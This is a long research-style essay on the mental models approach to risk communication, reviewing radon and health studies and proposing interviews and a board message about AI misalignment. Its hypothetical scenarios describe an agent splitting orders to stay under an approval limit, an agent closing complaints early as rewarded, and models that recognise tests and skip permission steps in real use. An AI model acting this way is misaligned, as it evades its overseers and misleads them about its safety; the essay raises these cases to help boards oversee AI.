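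The belief about switching off is also right for most agents companies use today. But someone has to notice the problem first, and by then an agent may have been making bad payments for months. Interviewers should therefore count the belief as a misconception only if the director thinks an off switch makes monitoring unnecessary.

The belief that misalignment requires malice could mislead a board in two ways. Some directors may dismiss misalignment because they don't believe software can hate anyone. Others may trust an agent because it is polite. The agent that closed complaints too early did what its training had rewarded, without being hostile or conscious.

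Overestimating the danger could do just as much harm. A director might assume that any misaligned system will escape and cannot be stopped, or might read the Delphi experts' 9% estimate for catastrophic harm as the chance of human extinction. Such a director could ban an agent that only drafts emails, or decide that permissions and monitoring are pointless, much as the homeowners saw no reason to test for radon. Researchers should correct exaggerated fears as readily as complacency, but not worries that some specialists share, such as the worry that a very capable system could prevent recovery.

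### What executives may know that specialists miss

Executives will also bring up things missing from an AI specialist's diagram, and some answers that sound like misconceptions may be correct statements about law or business.

A director who says, "We had a test report, so we were covered," may simply mean that the board did its legal duty. Mondaq's *The Board Director's Playbook* explains that the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on appropriate reports when certain conditions are met. An AI specialist might think the director believes that passing tests proves a system is safe. The interviewer should follow up by asking how the system would behave, because a report can protect directors from liability without preventing harm.

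"That's the supplier's problem" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the supplier caused the failure, has to fix it, or will pay for it. Executives often know the payment terms in their contracts, and AI specialists usually don't. For example, if an agent causes a $5 million loss and the contract limits the supplier's liability to $500,000, the company bears the other $4.5 million, even if everyone agrees that the supplier was at fault. The company also still chooses what the agent can access.

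Moving too slowly is also one of the biggest risks organisations face, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026). In the survey by Beasley and colleagues, 30% of executives were substantially concerned that competitors were getting more out of generative AI. Chief executives may feel this pressure personally, since those in BCG's survey thought that on average 35% of their performance evaluation depended on meeting targets for returns on AI. Directors put the share at 27%. Gibson reports that 56% of executives press ahead when governance lags.

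An executive who understands misalignment might therefore still refuse more testing. Suppose two more months of tests would cut the chance of a $5 million loss from 10% to 5%, saving $250,000 on average. If each month of delay costs the company $300,000, the tests would cost more than they save. (These figures are also invented, and they leave out losses to people outside the company.) Limiting the agent's access might make more sense. Interviewers who hear "we can't wait" should ask what waiting would cost before they mark the answer as a failure to understand the risk.

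The most likely additions to the expert model are therefore the supplier contract, the way the loss would be divided, and the cost of delay. The team may need a commercial lawyer to review these additions.

### Interviewing executives and directors

The design below is an untested proposal to interview 12 executives and 12 directors, each from a different company, for about 45 minutes each. Most should work for companies that deploy AI rather than develop it.

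Getting access to executives and directors may be the hardest part of the study. They can easily ignore a cold email from a researcher, so an introduction from a directors' association or an earlier participant would help. But people who agree to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than most, and participants tend to recommend people who think like them. To reach less interested people too, the invitation could describe the study as about how boards handle new technology, as long as participants learn about the focus on AI before they consent. The team should also recruit beyond chief AI officers. In BCG's survey, 47% of chief executives said they led on AI in practice, and few respondents thought a dedicated AI leader should be in charge.

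With 24 interviews, there is an 8% chance of missing a belief that 10% of the audience holds, or 29% if only half of those people mention it. The sample is also too small to compare executives with directors, because with 12 interviews per group, there is a 28% chance of missing a belief that 10% of that group holds. A later survey can be used to compare them.

Directors have a duty to keep company information confidential, and they may worry that a candid remark will turn up in a lawsuit. The researchers should explain in writing who will hear the interview recording, when they will delete it and how they will disguise the company. They should not promise absolute secrecy, because a court might demand their records, and they should ask participants not to discuss legal advice or unpublished incidents. A Mondaq article describes a hypothetical director who puts confidential details of an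 acquisition into a personal ChatGPT account and uses an AI program to listen to a board meeting. A researcher who uploads interview recordings to an ordinary online transcription service could expose confidential information in the same way.

Even with these protections, some people will give the company's official position. Asking about a fictional company gives them less to defend. Interviewing people alone should also help, since some directors told PwC that their boards' own performance reviews were not candid enough. The interviewer should not work for an AI supplier or a consultancy that hopes to win business. When an answer sounds rehearsed, asking "How would that work?" usually reveals more than asking whether the person believes it.

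After the broad opening question, the interviewer can read out a scenario. This one develops an example from Market Business News, which distinguishes between letting a purchasing agent read a catalogue and letting it place orders:

"A manufacturer wants an AI agent to buy its spare parts as cheaply as possible. The agent can choose suppliers and place orders of up to $10,000 without a manager's approval. It did well in a three-month trial, and management has asked the board to approve its use. What would you want to know?"

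The scenario mentions a successful trial but no failure, so directors can reveal without prompting how much they trust the trial. The interviewer then asks what could go wrong, how it would happen, who would notice and what the company could do.

The interviewer describes what happened next only after that. Six months later, an auditor finds that the agent has been splitting large orders into smaller ones, each below $10,000, although nobody told it to. The interviewer asks what the director thinks happened. A director who suspects a hacker or a dishonest employee may be treating misalignment as misuse, and one who says the supplier should fix the software may see it as a bug. A director who says the agent found splitting orders to be the quickest way to get parts has described misalignment quite well, even without knowing the word.

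The scenario may lead executives to talk about fraud more than they otherwise would, because they will recognise order splitting as a trick employees use to avoid approval. It will also make everyone who hears it think about money. The team should first try it on three or four recently retired directors, who are easier to reach and have less to protect. If nearly all of them talk about fraud, the team should change the second half of the story before using it with current board members.

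## How messages are written and tested, and whether they work

In step four, drafting, the team first chooses which gaps and misconceptions to address, because the survey usually reveals more than a short message can cover.

### Which gaps deserve the space

Fischhoff (2013), in *The sciences of science communication*, distinguishes the scientific results that an audience needs to know from all those that it would be nice to know. For someone deciding whether to pay for protection against a loss, simple arithmetic can draw that line. Let *p* be the probability of the loss, *L* its size, *r* the share of it that the protection removes and *C* the cost of the protection. On average the protection prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth buying when that amount is more than *C*. The threshold is therefore

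*p* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

A gap or misconception is critical if correcting it could change *p*, *r*, *L* or *C* enough to move the person across the threshold.

Suppose that a homeowner's radon test has come back high. Without a repair, there is a 1% chance that radon will give someone in the household lung cancer, a loss that she values at $500,000. A fan under the floor costs $1,000 and removes 80% of the risk. (All these figures are invented.) The fan is worth buying at any probability above

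1,000 ÷ (0.8 × 500,000) = 0.25%,

so she should buy it. The table shows what she would do if she held one false belief and was right about everything else.

| False belief | Threshold | Her estimate of *p* | Does she buy the fan? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is half what it really is | 0.25% | 0.5% | Yes | No |
| Radon causes breast cancer, not lung cancer | 0.25%, if she fears both equally | 1% | Yes | No |
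| A repair means tearing out floors for $10,000 | 2.5% | 1% | No | Yes |
| Contamination is permanent, so *r* is zero | None, because the fan is never worth buying | 1% | No | Yes |

Correcting the false belief about breast cancer would not change what this owner does, but it could change what a smoker does. In a house with much less radon, the chance of lung cancer might be 0.1% for a non-smoker and 0.5% for a smoker, so only the smoker should buy the fan. A smoker who does not know that radon harms the lungs has no reason to think her own risk is unusually high.

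A team that checks one belief at a time can miss critical gaps. For example, an owner might put the risk at 0.2%, which is below the threshold, and also think that the fan is useless because contamination is permanent. She will buy the fan only if the leaflet corrects both beliefs, so the team needs to look at which beliefs tend to occur together in the survey.

If there are still too many critical gaps to cover, the team can rank them by multiplying the number of people who hold each false belief by the average cost per person. Each critical belief in the table costs the owner $3,000 on average, because it leads her to pass up a $1,000 fan that would prevent an average loss of $4,000. If 40% of readers think contamination is permanent and 5% expect a $10,000 bill, the leaflet should correct the belief about permanence first.

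The rule also applies to needless spending. An owner with a harmless reading who is frightened enough to buy a $1,000 fan has a critical misconception too, and a message that prevents the purchase has succeeded. But the rule assumes that people care only about average losses. Many would pay more than their average loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance.

### From diagram to draft

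The expert model can supply the order of the text as well as its content. The writer follows the arrows in the diagram, giving each part a heading and each important arrow a sentence about how one thing affects the next. If readers get only a list of facts, they have to work out the connections themselves, and they will use the mental models they already have.

EPA's *A Citizen's Guide To Radon* follows the arrows in this way from the uranium in the soil to the build-up of gas indoors. A draft for owners who think contamination is permanent would have to continue as far as the repair. It might read:

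"Most of the radon in your house today came out of the ground in the last few days. Older radon has already turned into other substances. A fan can draw the gas out from under the floor before it gets into the house. The level then soon falls, and you don't need to replace your floors or walls."

Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend reinforcing what people already know as well as filling gaps and correcting mistakes. This passage builds on most readers' knowledge that a gas clears when nothing replaces it. Bostrom warns that people can take in a message and still keep the misconceptions it contradicts. A reader could accept that radon is a gas and still want new carpets, so the passage also states what the gas clearing means for the floors and walls.

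Bostrom's advice on format includes placing each fact with the decision it informs, because owners decide separately whether to test for radon, test again, make a repair and check that the repair worked. EPA's guide, for example, gives 4 picocuries per litre as the level above which a new radon-resistant house still needs a fan. That number is of little use to an owner who has no reading to compare it with.

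Readers probably interpret "likely" differently in "likely to catch a cold" and "likely to get AIDS". People also tend to underestimate how repeated exposures add up, so a writer may need to state the cumulative risk. For example, a 1% chance each year comes to about 18% over 20 years. Bostrom cites a 1988 review of health campaigns, which found that the frightening messages that worked had also offered a specific step with a quick benefit.

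### Trying the draft on readers

Kara Morgan and Fischhoff call the think-aloud test the simplest way to find out how a draft reads to someone outside the field. People from the audience read the draft and say whatever comes to mind. They may find a passage unclear, interpret it differently than the experts intended, look for something that isn't there, or dislike the tone.

Suppose someone reading the radon passage reaches "turned into other substances" and says, "What substances? Are those worse?" The explanation of radon has raised a new question about what it leaves behind. If the expert model doesn't cover that, the writers will have to go back to a specialist. Another reader says, "So I'll just open a window." She has understood that radon is a gas, but the draft doesn't explain that the level will rise again when she closes the window.

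The writers then revise the text and test it on new people, because the first readers already know what it is supposed to mean. Small rounds work well. If a passage confuses 30% of readers, a round of five has an 83% chance of including at least one person it confuses. A second round of five would also show whether the revision had caused a new problem.

Think-aloud tests don't measure how many people in the audience will understand the text, and they probably make people read more carefully than they would at home. Researchers therefore add other tests, such as true-false statements and problems. Readers can't solve a good problem by repeating a sentence from the text. One for the radon passage might be: "Your neighbour has installed a fan and now wants to replace her carpets to get rid of the leftover radon. What would you tell her?" If the message is meant to change behaviour, Bostrom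 advises measuring the behaviour itself, preferably without relying on people's own reports.

### The radon brochures

Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *Designing Risk Communications*, used the mental models approach to write two brochures about radon and compared them with one that the Environmental Protection Agency distributed widely. The new brochures contained roughly the same expert facts but met higher standards of structure, organisation and other content. According to *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a University of Exeter review, the full comparison included seven existing brochures. The researchers scored the brochures using criteria from their own approach, without testing readers, so the comparison shows that they followed their own advice but not that readers learned more.

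Bostrom and colleagues tested three radon brochures in a companion study. According to the Exeter review, the researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to different brochures or to an unrelated task. The students judged 58 true-false statements covering expert concepts and common misconceptions, and answered seven multiple-choice questions about health effects, detection and repairs. They also recalled what they had read, solved problems and thought aloud. Those who read the mental models brochures knew more afterwards and made more favourable comments.

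If the brochures contained much the same expert facts, the new ones probably did better because of how they arranged those facts and dealt with misconceptions, which is encouraging for step four. But the true-false test included the kind of misconceptions that the researchers had set out to correct, which favored their own brochures. The trial also shows little about how a homeowner would decide, because few undergraduates own a house.

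### Over 100 papers, 12 tests

The Exeter researchers carried out a scoping review, a quick survey of a field that helps others decide whether a full systematic review would be worthwhile. Their searches in February 2014 returned 2,504 records, including over 100 papers that used the mental models approach. In 90 of these papers, the work stopped before a message was developed. Only 12 studies had designed and tested a message. Their subjects ranged from carbon monoxide to nuclear power in space, and none dealt with AI.

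The reviewers report that all 12 studies found a positive effect on at least some outcomes. They state in the abstract that all 12 compared the message with a control, but in the text they identify controls in only eight. Of the other four, two compared formats of their own message, one measured knowledge before and after reading, and one checked whether readers could answer more than half the questions correctly. Studies like these can show that people learned something, but not that the method works better than another way of writing a message.

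Even "all positive" overstates the results, because the reviewers' table shows no difference on any outcome for a German trial of contraceptive brochures by Vogt and Schaefer (2012). One positive outcome is also a low bar for a study that measures several. If a message had no effect, a study testing three independent outcomes at the usual 5% level would still have a 14% chance of finding at least one significant difference, in either direction. Chance alone can't explain so many favourable results, but weak comparisons might.

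It is also unclear how many of the 12 studies tested the whole method. Only six reported developing the message by comparing expert and public mental models, and only four tested it with people from the intended audience. Eleven studies measured knowledge, by far the most common outcome, and only one measured behaviour.

### A video for young women

In that study, *Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk* (2004), Downs, Murray and colleagues randomly assigned 300 urban adolescent girls to an interactive video about sexually transmitted diseases, a book with the same content, or commercially available brochures. Participants could watch the parts of the hour-long video most relevant to them and had chances to watch it again later.

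Knowledge rose in all the groups, but not significantly more among those who watched the video. The video group was more likely to report abstinence in the first three months, but not after that. It also reported fewer condom failures in the next three months. Some other behaviours, including condom use, did not differ significantly between the groups.

Accounts of the effect on infections differ. The Exeter reviewers write that clinical testing showed girls in the control groups were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with a disease. But Downs and colleagues reported in 2004 that the significant difference was in self-reported diagnoses, and that a laboratory test for chlamydia showed only a non-significant trend in the same direction. In a later paper, *Behavioral Decision Research Intervention Reduces Risky Sexual Behavior*, Downs, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues say simply that the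 video reduced chlamydia infections.

The 2004 wording is safer because a girl can have an infection without knowing it, and so have no diagnosis to report. The laboratory result doesn't rule out a benefit, because the trial was small for detecting one. If 10% of one group and 5% of the other caught an infection (again, invented rates), researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result.

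The trial is better evidence for the video than for the method's way of choosing content. The book had the same content, so any advantage the video had over it must have come from something else, such as the video's interactive format. However, the interviews may have influenced that format. The researchers found in them that perceived social norms strongly affected young women's decisions, and they designed the video to help viewers find and carry out socially acceptable strategies. For example, a girl may know that condoms prevent infection but not know how to insist on one.

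The team later revised the video for more diverse audiences and tested the new version, *Seventeen Days*, in a second randomised trial. The trial enrolled 1,317 sexually active girls and young women aged 14 to 19 from 20 clinics and compared the video with one about safe driving. Murray, Ashcraft and Downs write in *Evaluation of Video Intervention on Sex-Related Psychosocial and Behavioral Outcomes* that even this trial was too small to detect differences in behaviour. They conclude that such videos are promising but need support from features of traditional programmes, such as a sense of connectedness.

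### Workplace chemicals and power lines

Niewöhner and colleagues (2004) worked with small British companies, the most business-like audience among the 12 studies in the Exeter review. They wrote short information sheets about solder flux, used in the electronics industry, and perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. They compared the sheets with existing material on the same hazards, using postal questionnaires, think-aloud tests and discussions in groups of two to four. People understood the new sheets better, but the study did not assign participants at random and its methods were qualitative.

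The researchers offered money and approached companies by telephone and post, but only 7% to 12% returned the questionnaire. Niewöhner and colleagues suggested that small companies with tight profit margins spend little on health and safety, and that their managers are reluctant to take part in safety surveys. Those who replied may have cared more about safety than most. If so, the sheets might work less well for others.

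Testing the sheets also taught them as much about how people saw the risks as their earlier interviews had. The Exeter reviewers take this as a reason to use more qualitative testing. It could also mean that the interviews had missed a good deal, since testing a draft based on a full picture of people's beliefs should not produce many surprises.

Read and Granger Morgan (1998) ran a much narrower test, aimed at correcting a single misconception about how the magnetic field from a high-voltage power line weakens with distance. Some way from the line, the field falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a house 200 metres away gets about a sixteenth of the field at 50 metres. Someone who thought that doubling the distance only halved the field would expect a quarter, and might needlessly turn down the house.

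The participants, over 80% of them students, answered questions in writing before and after seeing a graphic or a picture with varying amounts of text. They learned more than a control group that received no information. The message had only one belief to correct, so its effect is easy to identify. But any clear explanation might have taught people more than no explanation, so the result doesn't show that a team needs the mental models approach to write one. Read and Granger Morgan also didn't measure whether people's attitudes to power lines changed.

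### What the randomised trials add up to

Only five of the 12 studies randomly assigned people to messages. Three were the radon trial, the first video trial and Vogt and Schaefer's trial. The other two were a Swiss study of a booklet on mobile phone masts by Cousin and colleagues (2011) and an American study of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2009).

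| Trial | Compared with | Effect on knowledge | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues, radon | Another radon brochure, an unrelated task | Better | More favourable comments |
| Cousin and colleagues, phone masts | A newspaper article, a text about an abbey | Better | Better perception of the risk and better-founded choices of site |
| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, xenotransplantation | Other formats of the same message | Depended on the format | Mixed |
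| Downs and colleagues, sexually transmitted diseases | A book with the same content, commercial brochures | No significant difference | Some safer behaviour, fewer self-reported diagnoses |
| Vogt and Schaefer, contraception | Another brochure | No significant difference | None |

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues compared only versions of their own message, so their trial can't show whether the method is better than another. Of the other four trials, two found that the method improved knowledge more than the alternative, and two found no significant advantage. The two that found no advantage, by Downs and colleagues and by Vogt and Schaefer, were the ones the Exeter reviewers considered strongest in design, because they followed participants over several months. One of the two favourable trials compared the method's message with a newspaper article and a text about an abbey, neither of which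 was seriously designed for the same purpose.

### Objections and replies

The researchers usually write both the message and the quiz, so the quiz can favor their message. Suppose a quiz has 20 questions, five of them about facts that appear only in the researchers' brochure. Everyone gets 60% of the other 15 right. On those five, readers of the researchers' brochure get 90% right, while readers of a rival brochure guess and get 50%. The researchers' brochure then scores ten points higher on average, 67.5% to 57.5%, even though it doesn't explain anything better.

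Defenders of the method can reply that this is fair if those five facts are critical, because a brochure that omits critical facts should score worse. The researchers also base the quiz on the expert model and the interviews, not on the finished brochure. This is a good reply, but it depends on the researchers' judgment of which facts matter. An outside team could choose the questions, or the trial could test readers' decisions instead of their knowledge of facts.

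Which message works best can depend on what is measured. *Communicating radon risk effectively*, an interim report on a separate study of 2,300 homeowners, compares four experimental booklets, EPA's guide and a one-page fact sheet. The researchers measured what people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the level in their own home, and whether they felt they had enough information to decide about a repair. The fact sheet did poorly on every measure, but no booklet was best on all of them. A booklet that explained the risk in words did best on the quiz of what people had learned, while those with figures gave people a more realistic sense of their own risk.

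Only one of the 12 studies, the video trial, used a content-matched control, which is a comparison message that gives the same information in another form. The Exeter reviewers point out that without such a control, it is hard to know which feature of a message made the difference. But the mental models approach is largely a way of choosing content, so comparing messages with the same content leaves out most of what the method is supposed to contribute. To test that contribution, researchers need a comparison message of the same length and format whose writers chose the content in some other way. Five of the studies at least matched the format.

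Unfavourable results may also have gone unpublished. The Exeter reviewers raise this possibility, and they looked only at peer-reviewed journal articles in English. If 12 of the 90 projects that reported no message had tested one, found no benefit and left that out, the success rate would drop from nearly all to about half. There is no evidence that this happened. Many of those projects may have been meant only to find out what people believed, and journals did publish some disappointing results, including Vogt and Schaefer's. A related worry is that at least one of the original developers worked on each of the seven American studies. The reviewers saw no sign that those studies had better results, but 12 studies are too few to reveal anything except a large difference.

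The shortage of comparisons with competing methods is a harder criticism to answer. Researchers seldom reported how the control message was developed. Vogt and Schaefer came closest to such a comparison, since their control brochure followed standard recommendations for evidence-based patient information. They measured knowledge, attitudes and intentions before reading, straight afterwards and three months later, and the two brochures did equally well. Defenders can fairly say that readers of both brochures learned a lot, and can argue that the method should help more with a hazard that nobody has yet learned to explain well. Still, a team with a limited budget would reasonably choose whichever method is cheaper.

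Timmons and Lunn (2022), in *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon*, tried one such alternative on 1,700 adults in Ireland, taking their ideas from existing psychological research instead of interviewing homeowners first. Half the participants saw the correct answers to a set of questions about radon. This strengthened their belief that exposure would harm them (*L* in the threshold rule), but not their belief that their own home was affected (*p*).

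Participants then used one of 16 experimental maps or the Irish environmental agency's existing map to look up the risk where they lived. Maps with figures such as "1 in 5 homes" made people more willing to test than maps that only called an area high risk. With the best map, 72% more people were willing to test than with the existing one. Only about 100 people used each map, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. People who say they are willing to test also may not do it. Irish schemes that offered free kits had very low uptake, and some people may play down a risk to avoid the trouble of dealing with it. Still, the study suggests that a team can sometimes find and close a critical gap without mental models interviews.

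A head-to-head trial would be more informative than another comparison with an old leaflet. Two teams would get the same audience, budget and page limit, but only one would use the mental models approach. A third team would write the test questions before seeing either draft, and would include at least one real choice, such as whether to order a test kit. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other chose well, the trial would need nearly 400 readers per message to give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

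## Messages about AI misalignment for executives and boards

Nobody appears to have tested a message about misalignment on directors. The nearest experiment, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), concerns health advice from chatbots. It tested two ideas taken partly from the mental models approach: a warning should fit the decision people face, and it should explain how the risk arises.

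### Lower trust without surer decisions

Zhou and colleagues recruited 540 US adults online and kept the 500 who passed an attention check. A baseline group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" under a chatbot window. The other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing one risk and giving an example conversation about health. Two of the four versions of the cards used a general list of AI risks, and two used a list specific to health. One version of each began with extra cards on mechanisms, such as how a language model generates text from probabilities. Everyone then looked at the same five scripted conversations, on subjects such as arthritis and loneliness, and answered questions.

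The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Trust in AI for health information | Confidence about when to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, against the disclaimer | −0.45 (−0.66 to −0.24) | −0.14 (−0.35 to +0.07) |
| Health-specific cards, against general ones | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.05) | +0.06 (−0.14 to +0.27) |
| Cards with mechanisms, against cards without | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.06 (−0.27 to +0.14) |

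On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.73 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer. Average confidence was 3.85 and 3.97, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The mechanism cards matter most here because the mental models approach assumes that people decide better when they understand how a hazard works. These cards may have lowered trust slightly, though the main test was not significant (*p* = 0.071) and a second test only just was (*p* = 0.046). They did not raise confidence, and the interval is consistent with at most a small benefit.

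This is weaker evidence against the approach than it looks. Zhou and colleagues took the content of the cards from published lists of risks that specialists had written for researchers, developers and regulators, without first interviewing the audience to find out what it misunderstood. They also measured how confident people felt, not whether they chose well. In the baseline group, the people who knew least about language models were the most confident, so losing confidence might be an improvement for them.

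Knowledge of AI also seemed to affect how people responded to the warning. Only participants who did well on a two-question quiz about AI became more confident after reading the cards. This was one of several exploratory tests, but the result (*p* = 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. If directors react the same way, a message has to include the knowledge they need to act on the warning.

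The participants' comments suggest gaps in the cards. Many people concluded that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One doubted the examples because "I pay $20 a month for Chat GPT", and a director could similarly reply that the company has a better supplier. Another took an example about privacy to mean that an AI system was "able to pull a real person's medical records".

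### Wording, and one evening at Harvard

People who write board papers may worry that phrases such as "the model recognised the test" make software sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Of their 815 US participants, 718 read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version stated that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them" instead.

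Human-sounding wording made little or no difference in the study by Hou and colleagues. When they pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. They tested only a single reading, so years of such wording might still have an effect. They also didn't ask whether human-sounding words make people think that a misaligned system must be malicious, so a team would have to listen for that in think-aloud tests.

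The other 97 participants read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. Afterwards they had less confidence in safety testing, which is close to the belief that a message for directors would address. But Hou and colleagues compared their answers only with the ones they gave before reading, and asked different questions about testing each time. If the later questions were more likely to raise doubts, they could have caused some of the drop. Participants also came to see AI's effect on society as more negative, so they may have become more pessimistic about AI in general without learning anything specific about tests.

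A live event can also change people's views, at least among those new to the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then answered Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience for another 13.

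About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction, or to a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

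The survey had no control group, and people answered just after listening to one of its authors. They had also chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their starting estimates were far above 5%, the median answer from AI researchers to a similar question in 2023.

Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had known only a little. They may have understood the issue better, but people can also feel surer after hearing one side argued well, and the survey had no question that could distinguish the two. Directors who feel more confident after reading a board paper therefore may not understand the issue any better.

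### How managers react to bad news about AI

None of these three studies specifically recruited executives or directors, asked anyone to make decisions with a company's money, or tested whether people made better choices. Campaigners have more experience with decision-makers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez draws lessons from her meetings, but the meetings were not a trial.

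The closest randomised test on managers is about jobs rather than misalignment. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, most of them well below board level, one of three two-minute videos. Managers who watched a video about AI replacing workers were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt AI or argue for it than those who watched a neutral video. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no average effect, probably because most managers already thought well of AI.

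The managers who saw the video about job losses planned to adopt less AI and employ fewer staff. Simply expecting AI to do more of the work would have given them a reason to adopt more of it. They reported only intentions, minutes after watching, but the result suggests that messages about misalignment might turn directors who learn that tests can miss something against every AI project, including the safe ones.

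A campaigner may not mind that. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out how to mobilise the public, and for that purpose more concern is a success. But a message meant to support a decision fails if it makes a director reject a project worth approving.

### From one belief to one vote

Suppose that a company is about to release a model that has passed its safety tests, and that one director thinks the pass settles the matter. Another round of testing would delay the release at a cost of $20 million. If the model has a dangerous tendency that the tests missed, the loss will be $1 billion. The extra testing would remove half of that risk. (These figures are all illustrative.) By the threshold formula for buying protection, the extra testing is worth its cost if the risk is above

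20 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 4%.

The director puts the risk at 1%. At that risk, the extra testing would cost $20 million and prevent an average loss of $5 million, so she votes to release. She then learns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and raises her estimate to 6%. At 6%, the testing would prevent an average loss of $30 million, so she votes to delay.

A simple calculation shows how one fact could move her that far. Suppose that before seeing any test results she would have put the chance of a dangerous tendency at 10%, and that a safe model always passes. If she thinks the tests catch nine dangerous models in ten, the chance that a model is dangerous despite passing is

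(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1%.

If she now thinks the tests catch only four in ten, because dangerous models often recognise them, it is

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) = 6.3%.

On these figures, delay is worthwhile if the tests catch fewer than about 63% of dangerous models, so she doesn't need to know the exact catch rate. Specialists can't tell her whether the rate is below that, because it is still unclear how much a model's results change when it recognises a test. An honest message therefore can't state that the risk is 6%, but it can explain why a pass may be weaker evidence of safety than she thought, and help her find out how good these tests were.

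Learning that models recognise tests should also change what she expects from further testing. A model that recognised the first round might recognise the next one, in which case the extra testing would remove much less than half of the risk. At a risk of 6%, it has to remove more than

20 ÷ (0.06 × 1,000) = 33%

to be worth $20 million. If the company can only repeat the tests it already has, she may do better to vote for release with tight limits on what the model can do. A message that corrected her trust in the tests and stopped there could lead her to waste $20 million on more of them.

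The same director may not know how a transformer works (the neural network design behind most language models). An engineer could spend an afternoon showing her how the network weighs each word against the others, and the director would still put the risk at 1% and vote to release. That gap in her knowledge would matter if she were choosing between network designs.

Even her belief about tests is critical only when enough is at stake. If the largest plausible loss were $100 million, the threshold would be 40%, and she should release the model whether she puts the risk at 1% or 6%. The message therefore belongs in the board papers for a high-stakes release, where it can change a vote, more than in a general course on AI for directors.

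### A draft of about 120 words

This draft is for that director. Nobody has tested it.

> The model has passed its safety tests, which is good evidence against many faults but does not settle how it will behave once customers use it. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in ordinary use. A model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, though specialists disagree about how often this happens. More tests of the same kind may miss the same faults. Tests that closely resemble customers' work could reveal more, but waiting for them would cost $20 million. Before you vote, you could ask management, "If the model behaved well only because it recognised our tests, how would we know?" If the answer is convincing, releasing now may be the right choice.

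Most of the sentences address a candidate belief that could change the vote.

| Sentence | Belief it addresses |
|---|---|
| The model has passed… | "If tests can miss something, they are worthless" |
| It does not settle… | "A pass settles the matter" |
| Some models can recognise… | "A dangerous model would have failed" |
| A model can learn… | "Someone must have sabotaged it", or "software can't want to deceive us" |
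| Specialists disagree… | "The experts know the answer", in either direction |
| More tests of the same kind… | "We can fix this by testing more" |
| Tests that closely resemble… | "All tests are equally informative", or "waiting costs nothing" |
| Before you vote… | "I'm not technical, so I have nothing to ask" |
| If the answer is convincing… | "The safe vote is always to delay" |

The draft supplies a question because directors who are not specialists may not think of a good one. In *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, most of the experts reported that nonexpert boards often ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or react to the news with "Could that happen to us?" A board that had just read about the Hugging Face break-in could easily do the same. Management can prepare a smooth reply to any question it expects, so the team could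 add a line on what a good answer contains, such as a description of a test that the model could not have told apart from real work.

The message also has to reach people before they decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how Anthropic sent reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who then shared their decisions with the board. At OpenAI, such reports went to an internal safety group, and the company's leaders could decide without involving the group. Under arrangements like these, a message in the board's papers may arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. It would be more useful on the front page of the executives' report.

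Now suppose that a retired director reads the draft aloud. At the third sentence she stops and says, "Differently how? Slower?" She has understood that behaviour can change but not that the change could do harm, so she has no reason to think the risk is any higher. The writers replace that sentence with two:

> Some models can recognise when they are being tested. A model might ask permission before moving money during a test, but skip that step when working for a customer.

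The message is still short enough with the revision's ten extra words, but the example, like the scenarios that Li and colleagues used, may steer readers, leaving directors worried only about payments. Some may also conclude that the model they are reading about has already been caught moving money, much as one of Zhou and colleagues' participants read too much into the privacy example. In the next round, the writers should ask readers what else a model might do differently outside a test.

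### A trial with directors

To test whether the message works, a team could randomly assign directors to read either the message or an ordinary status report, then ask them to make decisions about new cases. The report would contain the same facts and suggested question at the same length, but organized under headings such as "Testing", "Limitations" and "Cost". The *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), from NACD, an American association of directors, includes a sample cybersecurity report to the board that the team could use as a template.

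Cybersecurity researchers are studying a similar question. Computer Weekly's *Dutch study uncovers cognitive biases undermining cyber security board decisions* describes an experiment by a researcher named Barre on whether presenting cyber risks in different ways reduces misreadings. He warns boards that a red, amber or green rating doesn't cover the full scope of a risk.

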